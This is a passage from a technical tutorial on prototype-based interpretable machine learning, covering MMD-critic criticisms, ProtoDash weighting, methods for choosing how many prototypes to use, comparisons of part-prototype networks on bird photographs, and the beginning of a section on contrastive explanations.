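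One could make the kernel narrower. Szabó points out that if all cases are distinct, a large enough γ will always satisfy the conditions, and for class A a γ of 4.5 is enough. But then hardly any two cases count as similar. Prototype 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.74 and prototype 9 gives 0.75, so the method barely distinguishes the centre of the group from the isolated case. For the 7,291 digits, the fourth condition would limit similarities to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Jitkrittum's slides present very large n as an open problem.

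Even with such a narrow kernel, the guarantee does not hold starting from the empty set. J for m prototypes is then close to 2/n − 1/m, which is negative when fewer than half of the n cases are prototypes. The empty set scores 0, so J falls when the first prototype is added, and every summary short enough to be useful scores lower than the empty set. The theorem can therefore apply only from the first prototype onwards, where it limits how far later choices fall short.

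Greedy selection can still work well. On class A it finds the best single prototype, one of the two best pairs, and a set of three with 93 per cent of the best score. Results like these are a stronger reason to use it than the 63 per cent figure.

### Criticisms and the witness function

The same mathematics shows where the prototypes misrepresent the data. MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition. Take any function that assigns a number to each case, and subtract its average over the prototypes from its average over the data. MMD is the largest difference that any function can produce, within a limit on the function's size. The function that produces it is called the witness function. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

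$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

It is positive where cases are more common than the prototypes suggest, and negative where they are less common.

| Case | f with prototype 1 | f with prototypes 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

MMD-critic scores each case by the absolute value of f and picks criticisms from the cases that aren't prototypes. With 1 as the only prototype, 9 is the criticism.

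If 9 becomes a prototype, the criticisms are 0 and 2, although both are close to prototype 1. This is because 9 is one of four cases but half of the prototypes, so the low group is under-represented. The user chooses the number of criticisms in advance, so the method may return some even when the prototypes fit well. Showing each criticism with its score would help people judge how serious the misfit is.

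If the method used only these scores, it might pick several nearly identical criticisms. It therefore maximises

$$\sum_{l \in C} |f(x_l)| + \log \det K_{C,C}$$

where C is the set of criticisms and K_{C,C} is the table of similarities among them. With a Gaussian kernel, the determinant is close to 1 if the criticisms are very different from one another and 0 if two of them are identical. For two criticisms with similarity s, the second term is log(1 − s²).

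Suppose class A had a fifth case at 9.1, and the case at 1 were the only prototype. The cases at 9 and 9.1 would each score 0.40, and those at 0 and 2 would each score 0.09. Based on these scores alone, the two criticisms would be 9 and 9.1. The second term lowers that pair's total to 0.80 − 3.92 = −3.12, while 9 paired with either 0 or 2 totals 0.49, so the method picks one of those pairs instead.

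When Kim and colleagues used neural network embeddings of photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These are unusual pictures of the breeds, but costumes may be common enough that someone studying the data would want to know about them.

In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2016), one reviewer objected that choosing criticisms looks like choosing outliers, yet the paper does not compare its method with any outlier detector. Another pointed out that people in the pilot study might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms.

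The scores differ from those of a typical outlier detector, though not always in a helpful way. Suppose again that eight A cases lie at each of 0, 1 and 2, and one lies at 9. With a single prototype at 1, an outlier detector would flag the case at 9. The witness function is only 0.04 there, because it is one case in 25, and 0.08 at 0 and 2. The seven cases at 1 that aren't prototypes score −0.44, so if criticisms are chosen by absolute value, the first is an exact copy of the prototype. Counting only positive values would avoid this, but would still rank the cases at 0 and 2 above the one at 9.

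### Prototypes with weights

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, which is why 9 counts as much as 1. ProtoDash, the method of Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, learns a separate weight for each prototype. The weights can't be negative, because a prototype that counts against the data it represents would confuse people. The method maximises

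$$l(w) = w^{T} \mu - \tfrac{1}{2} \, w^{T} K w$$

where w is the list of weights, μ_j is the average similarity of candidate j to the data, and K contains the similarities among the candidates. As with J, maximising l is the same as minimising the squared MMD. ProtoDash repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate j, compute the gradient, μ_j − Σ_i K_{ji} w_i, which measures how fast l would rise if j received a little weight.
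2. Add the candidate with the largest gradient.
3. Recompute all the weights.

The gradient is the witness function with weighted prototypes, so ProtoDash always adds the case that the current prototypes most under-represent. In class A, the first gradients are 0.35 at 0 and 2, 0.43 at 1, and 0.25 at 9. ProtoDash picks 1 and gives it a weight of 0.43. The gradients at 0 and 2 then drop to 0.19, while the gradient at 9 stays at 0.25, so ProtoDash picks 9 next and gives it a weight of 0.25.

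The weights lower the squared MMD for 1 and 9 from 0.16 to 0.09. They also break the tie with 0 and 2, which can get no lower than 0.11. But a prototype's weight isn't the share of cases it represents. The low group has three times as many cases as the group at 9, but its prototype has only 1.7 times the weight, because 0 and 2 are only partly similar to 1. The weights also needn't add up to 1. If they had to, they would be 0.59 and 0.41, and the squared MMD would be 0.14. An earlier version of the paper, *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), mentions weights that add up to 1 as a possible extension.

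The objective with weights is only weakly submodular, which means that the gain from adding prototypes together can exceed the sum of their separate gains, but only by a limited factor. With 1 as the first prototype, adding either 0 or 2 alone raises the objective by 0.020, but adding both raises it by 0.047. The separate gains sum to 86 per cent of the joint gain, whereas for a submodular function they would always sum to at least 100 per cent. An extra prototype can never make the fit worse, because its weight can be zero.

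Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that ProtoDash's set of m prototypes reaches at least this fraction of the best possible score:

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{c_{2m}}{\tilde{C}_1}\right)$$

For a Gaussian kernel, C̃₁ is 1, and c_{2m} is small if some group of 2m cases contains near-duplicates. For two prototypes in class A, the guaranteed fraction is about 39 per cent, which is lower than 63 per cent but holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian kernel at the width used here, where MMD-critic's conditions fail. ProtoDash in fact finds the best pair. But the guarantee falls towards zero when the data contain many near-duplicates.

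Other methods also give prototypes unequal weights. The greedy algorithm in *Optimal quantisation of probability measures using maximum mean discrepancy* (2020) can choose the same case more than once, so a case chosen twice counts double. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) describes a version that gives each new point a predetermined share of the total weight and reduces the weights of earlier points to make room. *SPOT* (2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, and proves that its objective is submodular.

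### How ProtoDash performed

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another, and two of its three main experiments use it this way. In the first, Gurumoorthy and colleagues had records of about 80 million customers of an online retailer, about 2 million of them in its loyalty group. They wanted to predict how much 9,878 customers had spent in the year before joining it. To train the prediction model, they combined the loyalty customers with about 1.5 million regular customers whom ProtoDash had selected as similar to them.

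The model had a much lower error than models trained on customers chosen by MMD-critic or k-medoids, or on all the data. Of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights, 83 joined the loyalty group the following year, so the weights picked out people close to that group. However, nobody could read 1.5 million prototypes, so the experiment shows that the method selects useful training data but doesn't show that it explains anything to a person.

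In the second experiment, the researchers chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images of handwritten digits to represent target sets in which one digit made up an increasing share. They then classified the target images by their nearest prototype. When all digits were equally common, ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids. As one digit became more dominant, it did much better, and when the target contained only one digit, almost all the prototypes it chose were images of that digit.

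ProtoDash has this advantage partly because k-medoids and the standard MMD-critic chose their prototypes without using the target set. The earlier version of the paper adds a fairer comparison, in which MMD-critic could use the target set too. Gurumoorthy and colleagues report that this improved MMD-critic's results, but that ProtoDash still did better on the digits and on the retail data, where its error was less than half of MMD-critic's.

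In the third experiment, Gurumoorthy and colleagues applied ProtoDash to 40 US health questionnaires answered by the same 5,924 people. They ranked the questionnaires by how well ten prototypes from each represented the others. Their top ten overlapped more with a public health expert's list than the other methods' top tens did. Of all the questionnaires, the one on early childhood best represented the one on income, so they infer that early childhood most affects income. They cite a study of social mobility in support, but the ranking only shows that the prototypes match well, which could happen without any causal link.

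In all three experiments, ProtoDash did about as well as ProtoGreedy, a slower version that recomputes the weights for every candidate before choosing one. On the retail data, ProtoDash ran more than three times as fast.

### When a rare group hardly counts

If eight A cases lie at each of 0, 1 and 2 and one lies at 9, MMD-critic chooses 0, 1 and 2 as its first three prototypes. The squared MMD is then only 0.002, almost a perfect score, even though the case at 9 is 7 away from the nearest prototype. Bien and Tibshirani's method, with ε set to 1.5, would still give that case a prototype.

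In the weighted version, a rare group can have little effect on MMD. If a group makes up a share p of the data, and its members are identical and resemble no one else, giving it a prototype lowers the squared MMD by p². For the case at 9 in the original class A, p is 1/4 and the reduction is 0.0625. For a group of 100 patients among 10,000, the reduction is 0.0001, so a method that stops when improvements become small may never give them a prototype. Under a distance limit, by contrast, all 100 would count as uncovered.

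Leaving out 9 does no harm if it is only a labelling error. But if 9 represents patients with a rare form of a disease, a summary without it could mislead their doctors, even if the summary matches the overall distribution well.

Criticisms can reveal a rare case that the prototypes miss. Once 0, 1 and 2 are prototypes in the crowded version of class A, 9 has the highest witness score of the remaining cases, at 0.04, so MMD-critic shows it as the first criticism. This works only because the larger group is already well represented. ProtoDash treats the cases farthest from its prototypes as criticisms, so it would pick 9 even with a single prototype at 1. If the rare group is already known, ProtoDash can also use it as the target and choose prototypes for it separately.

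### Criticisms and dissimilar prototypes

Whether a case is a criticism depends on the whole set of prototypes, while a dissimilar prototype is one that doesn't resemble a particular input. With prototypes at 1 and 6 for the seven points, 9 is the criticism for any input. For an input at 1.2, the dissimilar prototype is 6, but for an input at 6.3 it is 1.

A criticism can closely resemble the input. An input at 8.4 has a similarity of 0.70 to the criticism at 9, but only 0.003 to the prototype at 6 and almost none to the prototype at 1. Showing the criticism would warn a reader that a case from another class is much closer to the input than the nearest prototype is.

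If 9 becomes a prototype, it is a dissimilar prototype for an input at 1.2, even though it belongs to class A, the class that the nearest-prototype rule predicts for that input.

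## How many prototypes to use

Whether the case at 9 became a prototype depended on a setting that a person had to choose, such as a distance limit, a penalty for each prototype or the number of prototypes itself. The phrase "number of prototypes" can mean the number the model stores, the number that decide an input's class or the number an explanation shows. With prototypes at 1, 6 and 9, the model stores three, two for class A and one for class B. Under the nearest-prototype rule, only the closest one decides an input's class, and an explanation might show just that one or the closest from each class.

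### Four counts

The table lists these four counts for ProtoPNet and Peng and colleagues' ProtoSolo, two networks that classify 200 bird species. A prototype is active if its similarity score meaningfully changes a class's total.

| Count | ProtoPNet | ProtoSolo | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the model | 2,000 | 2,000 | Coverage, stability, effort of checking the whole model |
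| Per class | 10 | 10 | How much of a class's variety the model can represent |
| Active in one prediction | 10 for each class | 1 for each class | Accuracy, effort of reading a complete explanation |
| Shown to a person | About 10 | 1 for each class shown | Effort of reading, and how much the display leaves out |

Storing more prototypes can improve coverage, because more cases have a prototype close by, but it can also reduce stability, as it did for PCX. The number of prototypes shown to a person can't affect the model's accuracy, because the model has already made its prediction.

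Peng and colleagues report results for ProtoPNet that help distinguish the number of prototypes stored from the number used. In one variant, each class stores ten prototypes but uses only the highest-scoring one. In another, each class has only one prototype.

| Stored per class | Active per class | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 72.4% | 87.4% |
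| 1 | 1 | 72.6% | 87.7% |

On birds, accuracy depended on how many prototypes the network could use at a time. Storing nine extra prototypes per species made no real difference when only one could be active. On cars, the versions with one active prototype were 1.6 points more accurate, but this is weak evidence because the projection step alone changes ProtoPNet's accuracy on cars by 3.8 points.

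### Fixed counts, costs and stopping rules

The simplest rule is to use the same number of prototypes for every class, as ProtoPNet does. But some classes are more varied than others and need more prototypes. The set-cover method, for example, kept 7 images of the digit 1 and 661 of the digit 2. Elhadri and colleagues add that a fixed number per class produces duplicates, because some parts of an object distinguish a whole group of classes from the others. If ten species share a red throat, ProtoPNet may learn ten prototypes of a red throat. Elhadri and colleagues also compare finding the best number of prototypes to finding the best architecture for a neural network, since this number sets the width of a layer that all the evidence passes through.

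Another approach penalizes each added prototype, as Bien and Tibshirani's method does with λ. More varied classes can then get more prototypes, but the user has to choose λ and ε instead of the number of prototypes.

*A-PETE* presents an algorithm of the same name that stops automatically when selecting prototypes for a random forest. It builds on a k-medoids method by Tan and colleagues that required the user to set the number. At each step, it adds the case that most reduces the total distance from the training cases to the nearest prototype of their class. It stops when

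$$\frac{|\Delta - \Delta'|}{\Delta'} < \alpha$$

where Δ′ is the reduction from the newest prototype, Δ is the reduction from the one before, and α is a threshold, normally 0.05. Before a class has any prototypes, its cases count as being at the maximum distance.

This rule compares two successive reductions and doesn't check whether either is small. On the seven points, the maximum distance is 9. The prototype at 1 reduces the total distance by 26, the one at 6 by 25 and the one at 9 by 8, and each further prototype reduces it by 1. After the second prototype, the ratio is 1/25, or 0.04. With α at 0.05, the algorithm therefore stops with the prototypes at 1 and 6, although adding 9 would reduce the total from 12 to 4. With α at 0.01, it continues until two successive prototypes each reduce the total by 1, which gives five prototypes, and no α between 0 and 1 gives three.

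Larger data sets should have smoother sequences of reductions, and their published results look more sensible. The table compares A-PETE with an earlier method, for which the experimenters searched for the best number of prototypes up to 20. It reports the accuracy of the nearest-prototype rule, weighted by class, and the last column gives the forest's own accuracy.

| Data set | A-PETE | Best number up to 20 | Forest |
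|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7 prototypes, 0.92 | 8 prototypes, 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 5 prototypes, 0.73 | 3 prototypes, 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Criminal reoffending | 23 prototypes, 0.32 | 20 prototypes, 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Heart catheterisation | 9 prototypes, 0.73 | 12 prototypes, 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 19 prototypes, 0.97 | 14 prototypes, 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Guitars and mandolins | 6 prototypes, 0.70 | 16 prototypes, 0.70 | 0.69 |

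Automatic stopping was as accurate as a search on most of these data sets. On the reoffending data, however, A-PETE stopped at 23 prototypes that reproduced the forest's behaviour poorly. The experimenters had also lowered α to 0.01 for the reoffending and heart data, because 0.05 gave poor results. Automatic stopping therefore still required a person to check the results and adjust α.

### Likelihood and infinite mixtures

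If the prototypes are the centres of a Gaussian mixture, as in PCX, statistics offers standard ways to choose their number. One is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the mixture, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted mixture makes the data. A lower value is better. Each extra Gaussian can raise the likelihood, but it also adds to k.

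Suppose every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. For class A, one Gaussian gives a BIC of 58.7, two give 18.0 and three give 20.8. The lowest BIC is best, so we use two Gaussians, with centres at 1 and 9. If the standard deviation is 4, one Gaussian gives 23.0 and two give 25.7, so we use one. Much like ε, the standard deviation determines how far a case can lie from a prototype before another prototype is needed. This example only illustrates how the criterion works, because four cases are far too few for the approximation behind it.

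An infinite mixture doesn't fix a maximum number of groups. In the usual version, the Dirichlet process, each case either joins an existing group, with a probability that depends on the group's size, or starts a new one. Before one looks at the values, the i-th case starts a new group with probability

$$\frac{c}{c + i - 1}$$

where c is a parameter that the user sets or estimates. With c at 1, one expects about 2.6 groups among 7 cases and 9.5 among 7,291. The data then change these expectations. The number can therefore grow as new cases arrive, which suits a hospital that keeps admitting patients, but it still depends on c and on how much each group may vary.

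### Sharing, trees and sparse weights

Several methods reduce the total number of prototypes in a part-prototype network by letting classes share them. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that respond similarly to the training images. ProtoPool gives all classes a common pool from the start, and training determines which prototypes each class uses. Neither method directly limits how many prototypes are active in one prediction.

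Each branching point in ProtoTree's decision tree has a prototype of an image part, and the network goes left or right depending on whether the image contains that part. A binary tree with a separate endpoint for each of 200 species needs at least 199 branching points, but one image passes through only about eight. The model can therefore store many prototypes and still explain each prediction with only a few.

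A tree can also use fewer prototypes than the nearest-prototype rule. A single test that assigns a case to B if it lies within 1.5 of the prototype at 6, and to A otherwise, classifies all seven points correctly with one prototype. But the only explanation it gives for an A is that the case doesn't resemble 6, so the reader never sees an example of an A.

PIP-Net, which also forbids negative weights, pushes most of the weights between prototypes and classes to zero, so each class depends on only a few prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues point out that it can abstain if an image doesn't confidently match any prototype.

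ProtoSolo keeps ten prototypes per class and uses only the best match from each. The total for class k is approximately

$$w_k \max_{u} g_{k,u}(x)$$

where g is the similarity score of the class's u-th prototype and w is the class's weight. Suppose an image scores 3 on both prototypes of class A and 4 on the only prototype of class B, and all the weights are 1. ProtoPNet adds up the scores and predicts A by 6 to 4, whereas ProtoSolo predicts B by 4 to 3. It can't combine several moderate matches, which may be why it does worse on birds.

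The single-match rule makes a complete explanation much shorter than ProtoPNet's, which needed an average of 217 matches to guarantee a bird prediction. If the weights were equal, the highest score in the whole model would determine the prediction, but ProtoSolo's weights differ slightly. In one example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross scores 4.99 on a prototype of that species, which contributes 15.89 to that class's total, and 1.92 on a western gull prototype, which contributes 5.11. The implied weights are about 3.2 and 2.7, so the model would still predict the albatross if the gull prototype scored 5.5. Because the scores alone don't determine the prediction, a reader also needs the weight, which Peng and colleagues include in the explanation.

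### Accuracies on the bird photographs

Papers on these networks usually compare accuracy on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The table combines three such comparisons, from the ProtoSolo paper, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) and *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026). The network in *OPAL* fixes its prototypes before training. DAPL, the network in *Diverse by Design*, is designed to keep prototypes from duplicating one another.

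| Method | Number given | What it probably counts | ProtoSolo comparison | OPAL comparison | DAPL comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 10 | Per class | 79.2% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | Stored in the model | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Stored in the model | 80.3% | 85.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 8.3 | Tests for one image | 82.2% | 82.2% | – |
| PIP-Net | 12 | Active in one prediction | 82.0% | 84.3% | – |
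| ProtoSolo | 1 | Active per class | 74.9% | – | – |
| OPAL | 5 | Per class | – | 85.6% | – |
| DAPL | 10 | Per class | – | – | 81.7% |
| *Underlying network* | | | ResNet-50 for ProtoSolo, not given for the others | ConvNeXt-Tiny for OPAL, mixed for the others | DenseNet-161 |
| *Photographs cropped to the bird* | | | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

The numbers in the second column don't measure the same thing. Peng and colleagues present all of theirs as the number of prototypes needed to explain one class, but ProtoPool seems unlikely to need 202 for a single species. Ma and colleagues used a bird network with 202 prototypes in total, so 202 is almost certainly the size of the pool. ProtoSolo's total would be 2,000. Comparing its 1 with ProtoPool's 202 makes the difference look far larger than it is.

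The accuracies aren't directly comparable either, because they depend heavily on the image network used. In Carretero and colleagues' tests on these birds, ResNet-50 scored 72.6 per cent and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 84.2 per cent without prototypes. Adding OPAL raised these scores to 80.8 and 85.6. The gap between the two plain networks is larger than that between any two prototype methods within a single column. Carretero and colleagues also took some rival scores from earlier papers, which probably explains why ProtoPool scores 5 points higher in their comparison than in ProtoSolo's.

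Peng and colleagues claim that ProtoSolo matches the best interpretable methods in accuracy. The results in their table support this for cars, where ProtoSolo scored highest at 89.5 per cent, but not for birds, where it scored 74.9 per cent, more than 10 points below the best.

### Ten prototypes that show the same wing

Ten prototypes per class may cover far fewer than ten different features. In one example from Lin and Wright, six of a species' ten ProtoPNet prototypes show nearly the same wing pattern. In another, five of the American goldfinch's ten prototypes respond to the background. Lin and Wright argue that training favours duplicates because several prototypes can reduce the loss by matching the same distinctive feature.

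DAPL has ten attention heads, parts of the network that each combine information from across the image differently. It compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of a different head, which should lead the prototypes to learn different features. Lin and Wright describe this as enforcing diversity through the architecture instead of through extra penalties. But they acknowledge in their supplement that the architecture doesn't guarantee distinct prototypes, and they add a penalty that pushes the heads' prototypes apart. Coverage was 0.523 with a very weak penalty, peaked at 0.600 with a moderate one, and fell to between 0.434 and 0.579 with strong ones.

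Coverage here means coverage of a bird's parts, such as its beak or wing. A prototype counts as capturing a part if its active region overlaps more than 20 per cent of the part's area. Precision is the share of prototypes that capture at least one part, and recall is the share of parts that at least one prototype captures. The two other measures combine as follows:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Redundancy} + \text{Imbalance}}{2}$$

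Redundancy measures how much the active regions of prototypes for the same part overlap. Imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes spread over the parts. If five of ten prototypes show the background and the other five together capture two of the 15 labelled parts, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.13 and coverage is 0.21.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
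| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with foreground training | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

Foreground training uses the bird outlines included in the data set to penalise prototypes that respond to the background. It accounts for more than half of DAPL's gain in diversity over ProtoPNet, so much of the improvement comes from extra information about where the bird is rather than from the new architecture. ProtoPShare's coverage is also almost the same as DAPL's, although merging leaves it with fewer prototypes.

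These measures can't determine the best number of prototypes. A single prototype whose active region spans the whole bird would score 1 for coverage, because it captures all 15 parts, and 1 for diversity, because it spreads evenly over the parts and has no other prototype to overlap with. But a person would learn from it only that the network had looked at the bird.

### Prototypes at right angles

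OPAL fixes the prototypes' positions instead of learning them. With 200 species and five prototypes per species, its embedding space has 1,000 dimensions. Each prototype is a vector of length 1 along a different axis, at right angles to all the others, so the prototypes are orthonormal. Training adjusts the image network until certain parts of an image activate the right axes. OPAL shows a prototype to a person by displaying the parts of images that most activate its axis.

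Orthonormal prototypes could still all respond to the same part of an image, since right angles in the embedding don't prevent this. Carretero and colleagues therefore make the prototypes compete at each location. A softmax divides a total activation of 1 among all the prototypes there, so two of them can't both respond strongly to the same place. The network keeps each prototype's highest activation in the image and compares the resulting vector with a target for each class:

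$$a_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{c,j}$$

where m is the number of prototypes per class and p_{c,j} is the j-th prototype of class c. The target gives equal weight to all of them. If the activation falls on only one of five prototypes, the similarity to the target is 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of what it would be if the activation were spread evenly with the same overall strength. This rewards the network for finding evidence for every prototype.

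To measure duplication, Carretero and colleagues count how many different locations a class's prototypes select in an image:

$$\text{Collapse} = 1 - \frac{\text{different locations} - 1}{m - 1}$$

The measure is 0 if five prototypes select five different locations, 0.5 if they select three, and 1 if they all select the same one. The table shows averages for three data sets, with and without competition between the prototypes.

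| Data set | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 77.3% | 1.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.2% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dog breeds | 93.6% | 4.9% | 87.2% | 86.9% |

Without competition between prototypes, the five prototypes of a dog breed selected only about 1.3 different locations on average, yet the network was slightly more accurate than with it. A model's five prototypes can therefore repeat one piece of evidence, and this may not show in its accuracy. The collapse score can also miss repetition, because it counts two neighbouring locations as different even if both lie on the same ear. Competition also forces prototypes towards different locations, which almost guarantees a low score.

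A stronger test uses labelled bird parts. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype lands on the same part in different photographs, and stability measures whether it still does after random noise is added. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition and the step that keeps only the highest activation, accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. These losses matter to someone who relies on the explanation, but the change in accuracy barely reflects them.

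They also varied the number of prototypes per class while keeping the rest of the training the same. This tests the effect of the number better than comparing different methods does.

| Prototypes per class | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
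| 10 | 84.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 86.5% | 95.3% |
| Same network without prototypes | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |

Ten prototypes were never the best choice. Carretero and colleagues observed that with ten, a few selected uninformative places, including the background, and suggest that a class has a limited number of distinctive parts. The equal weights in the target may contribute, because they reward the network for activating all ten even if it has no useful evidence for some of them. For cats and dogs, one prototype did as well as three and slightly better than five, though the differences are within the variation between training runs.

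### When the count hardly affects performance

*ProtoPathway* (Gallagher-Syed, Pitzalis and colleagues, 2026) predicts cancer patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours and measurements of gene activity. Its prototypes represent types of tissue. The network assigns each image patch to the prototypes in proportion to similarity, then averages the patches for each prototype. All patients share the same prototypes, so there is no separate number of prototypes for each class.

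One study tested 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 prototypes on 359 bladder cancer patients. The concordance index, the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients by survival (0.5 for a random ranking), was 0.635 with 4 prototypes, 0.646 with 16 and 0.619 with 64. The standard errors overlapped across the whole range (the standard error was 0.075 with 16 prototypes), so it is unclear from these results which number predicts best.

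The number of prototypes may still matter for other models. A network that used only the gene measurements scored 0.645, almost the same as the full model with 16 prototypes, so a poor choice of image prototypes may have little effect on this model's score.

Gallagher-Syed and colleagues chose 16 prototypes partly for interpretability. They thought 4 would merge tissues with different implications for survival, such as muscle and connective tissue, while 64 would split the same tissue among several prototypes. By their description of the 16, five show tumour and the tissue around it, three show immune cells or dead tissue, two show muscle or connective tissue, and two show fat. A reader still sees some duplication, although the five tumour prototypes may differ in ways that matter to a pathologist.

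Adding prototypes also makes the rest of the explanation longer, because the model links each prototype to 662 biological pathways, which are groups of genes that act together. Sixteen prototypes give 10,592 links, and 64 would give 42,368. Gallagher-Syed and colleagues call the table for 16 prototypes compact enough to inspect directly, but few people could read even 10,592 links without first ranking or filtering them.

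### Are fewer prototypes easier to understand?

Fewer prototypes take less time to read, and *A-PETE* cites people's limited cognitive capacity as a reason to stay at around 20. Peng and colleagues call one prototype per class the theoretical optimum for cognitive complexity, but they measured complexity by counting prototypes, which assumes each is equally easy to understand.

With fewer prototypes, each has to represent more varied cases. On the seven points, with prototypes at 1 and 6, the average distance from a case to the nearest prototype of its own class is 1.7. Adding a third prototype at 9 reduces it to 0.6. A reader has one more case to look at, but no longer has to imagine how the prototype at 1 could represent a case at 9.

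Merging prototypes in a network can cause the same problem. In the figures that Carretero and colleagues compiled for birds, ProtoPNet's consistency is 28.3 and ProtoPShare's is 9.9. This suggests that a merged prototype lands on different parts of the bird in different photographs, which would make it harder to say what the prototype represents. If merged prototypes do respond to several parts, that may also help explain why ProtoPShare covered more parts in Lin and Wright's test.

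Sharing prototypes doesn't always have this effect. ProtoPool, which also has far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, has a consistency of 35.7. The underlying networks may differ, so these differences in consistency can't be attributed to the number of prototypes alone. But they are evidence against the assumption that a smaller set is automatically easier to interpret. ProtoPool's prototypes can also be ambiguous despite their higher consistency. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which it is unclear what single patches from a brown thrasher, a North American songbird, are meant to show.

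### No single best number

In their survey, revised in 2026, Elhadri and colleagues conclude that methods such as pooling, merging and trees reduce redundancy but don't identify the optimal number of prototypes. They describe a trade-off between interpretability, which improves with fewer prototypes, and accuracy, which improves with more, but they note that a larger set also lets a model learn prototypes with clearer meanings.

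The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not always hold. In OPAL, accuracy fell on all five data sets when the number of prototypes rose from five to ten. A set of prototypes can also be hard to interpret if it is so small that it merges different things or so large that it repeats the same thing.

One way to define the optimal number of prototypes is to decide how much accuracy each extra one must add. If each extra prototype per class must add at least half a percentage point, the best number in OPAL's results is three for birds, cars and flowers, and one for both pet data sets. If it must add at least a tenth of a point, the best number is five for every data set except the mixed cats and dogs, where it is still one. These are the best of the four numbers that Carretero and colleagues tried, with accuracy as the only benefit considered.

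The right number of prototypes depends on who will read the explanation and why. Someone checking one bird identification with OPAL would look at five prototypes, whereas an auditor checking the whole model would need to look at 1,000. Someone looking for rare cases may need a prototype that doesn't improve overall accuracy. Even for the seven points, one prototype is enough for a decision tree, the nearest-prototype rule needs three, and a reader who wants to know the exact range of each class needs at least the cases at 0, 5, 7 and 9.

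## Contrastive explanations: why this class and not that one

With prototypes at 1, 6 and 9, the nearest-prototype rule assigns an input at 7.6 to class A, because A's prototype at 9 is 1.4 away and B's prototype at 6 is 1.6 away. The usual explanation would be "this input resembles 9, a known A". But the input resembles 6 almost as much, so this doesn't explain why the input was assigned to A rather than B.

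"Why A rather than B?" is a contrastive question. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls A the fact and B the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to one another, Miller (2018) reports that most authors think every why-question has a foil, even if it is unstated.

Whether an explanation is a good answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either choice equally well. "It resembles 9" fails for the input at 7.6 for much the same reason, because "it resembles 6" is about equally true.

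### A difference against a shared background

Lipton requires the fact and foil in a sensible contrastive question to have "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". Miller gives the example of a program that classifies arthropods. To explain why the program labelled an animal a beetle rather than a spider, the explanation need only mention that the animal has six legs. Six legs alone don't make an animal a beetle, so a complete explanation would also have to include features such as its eyes and wings.

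Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, turn Lipton's idea into a definition for classifiers written as logical formulas. Given two cases from different classes, their method looks for one statement that is true of the first case, one that is true of the second, and a third, the context, that is true of both. Each case's own statement and the context must together guarantee its class. The method minimizes the total length of the three statements and breaks ties by choosing the longest context. For a cat and a dog, "cannot fly" would belong in the context, because it separates both animals from crows but not from each other.

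In one example, a case belongs to the first class if exactly two of the features p, q and r are present, and to the second class if exactly one is. One case has p and q, and another has only p. The difference is q, and the shared context is that p is present and r is absent. The context matters because a case with only q belongs to the second class.

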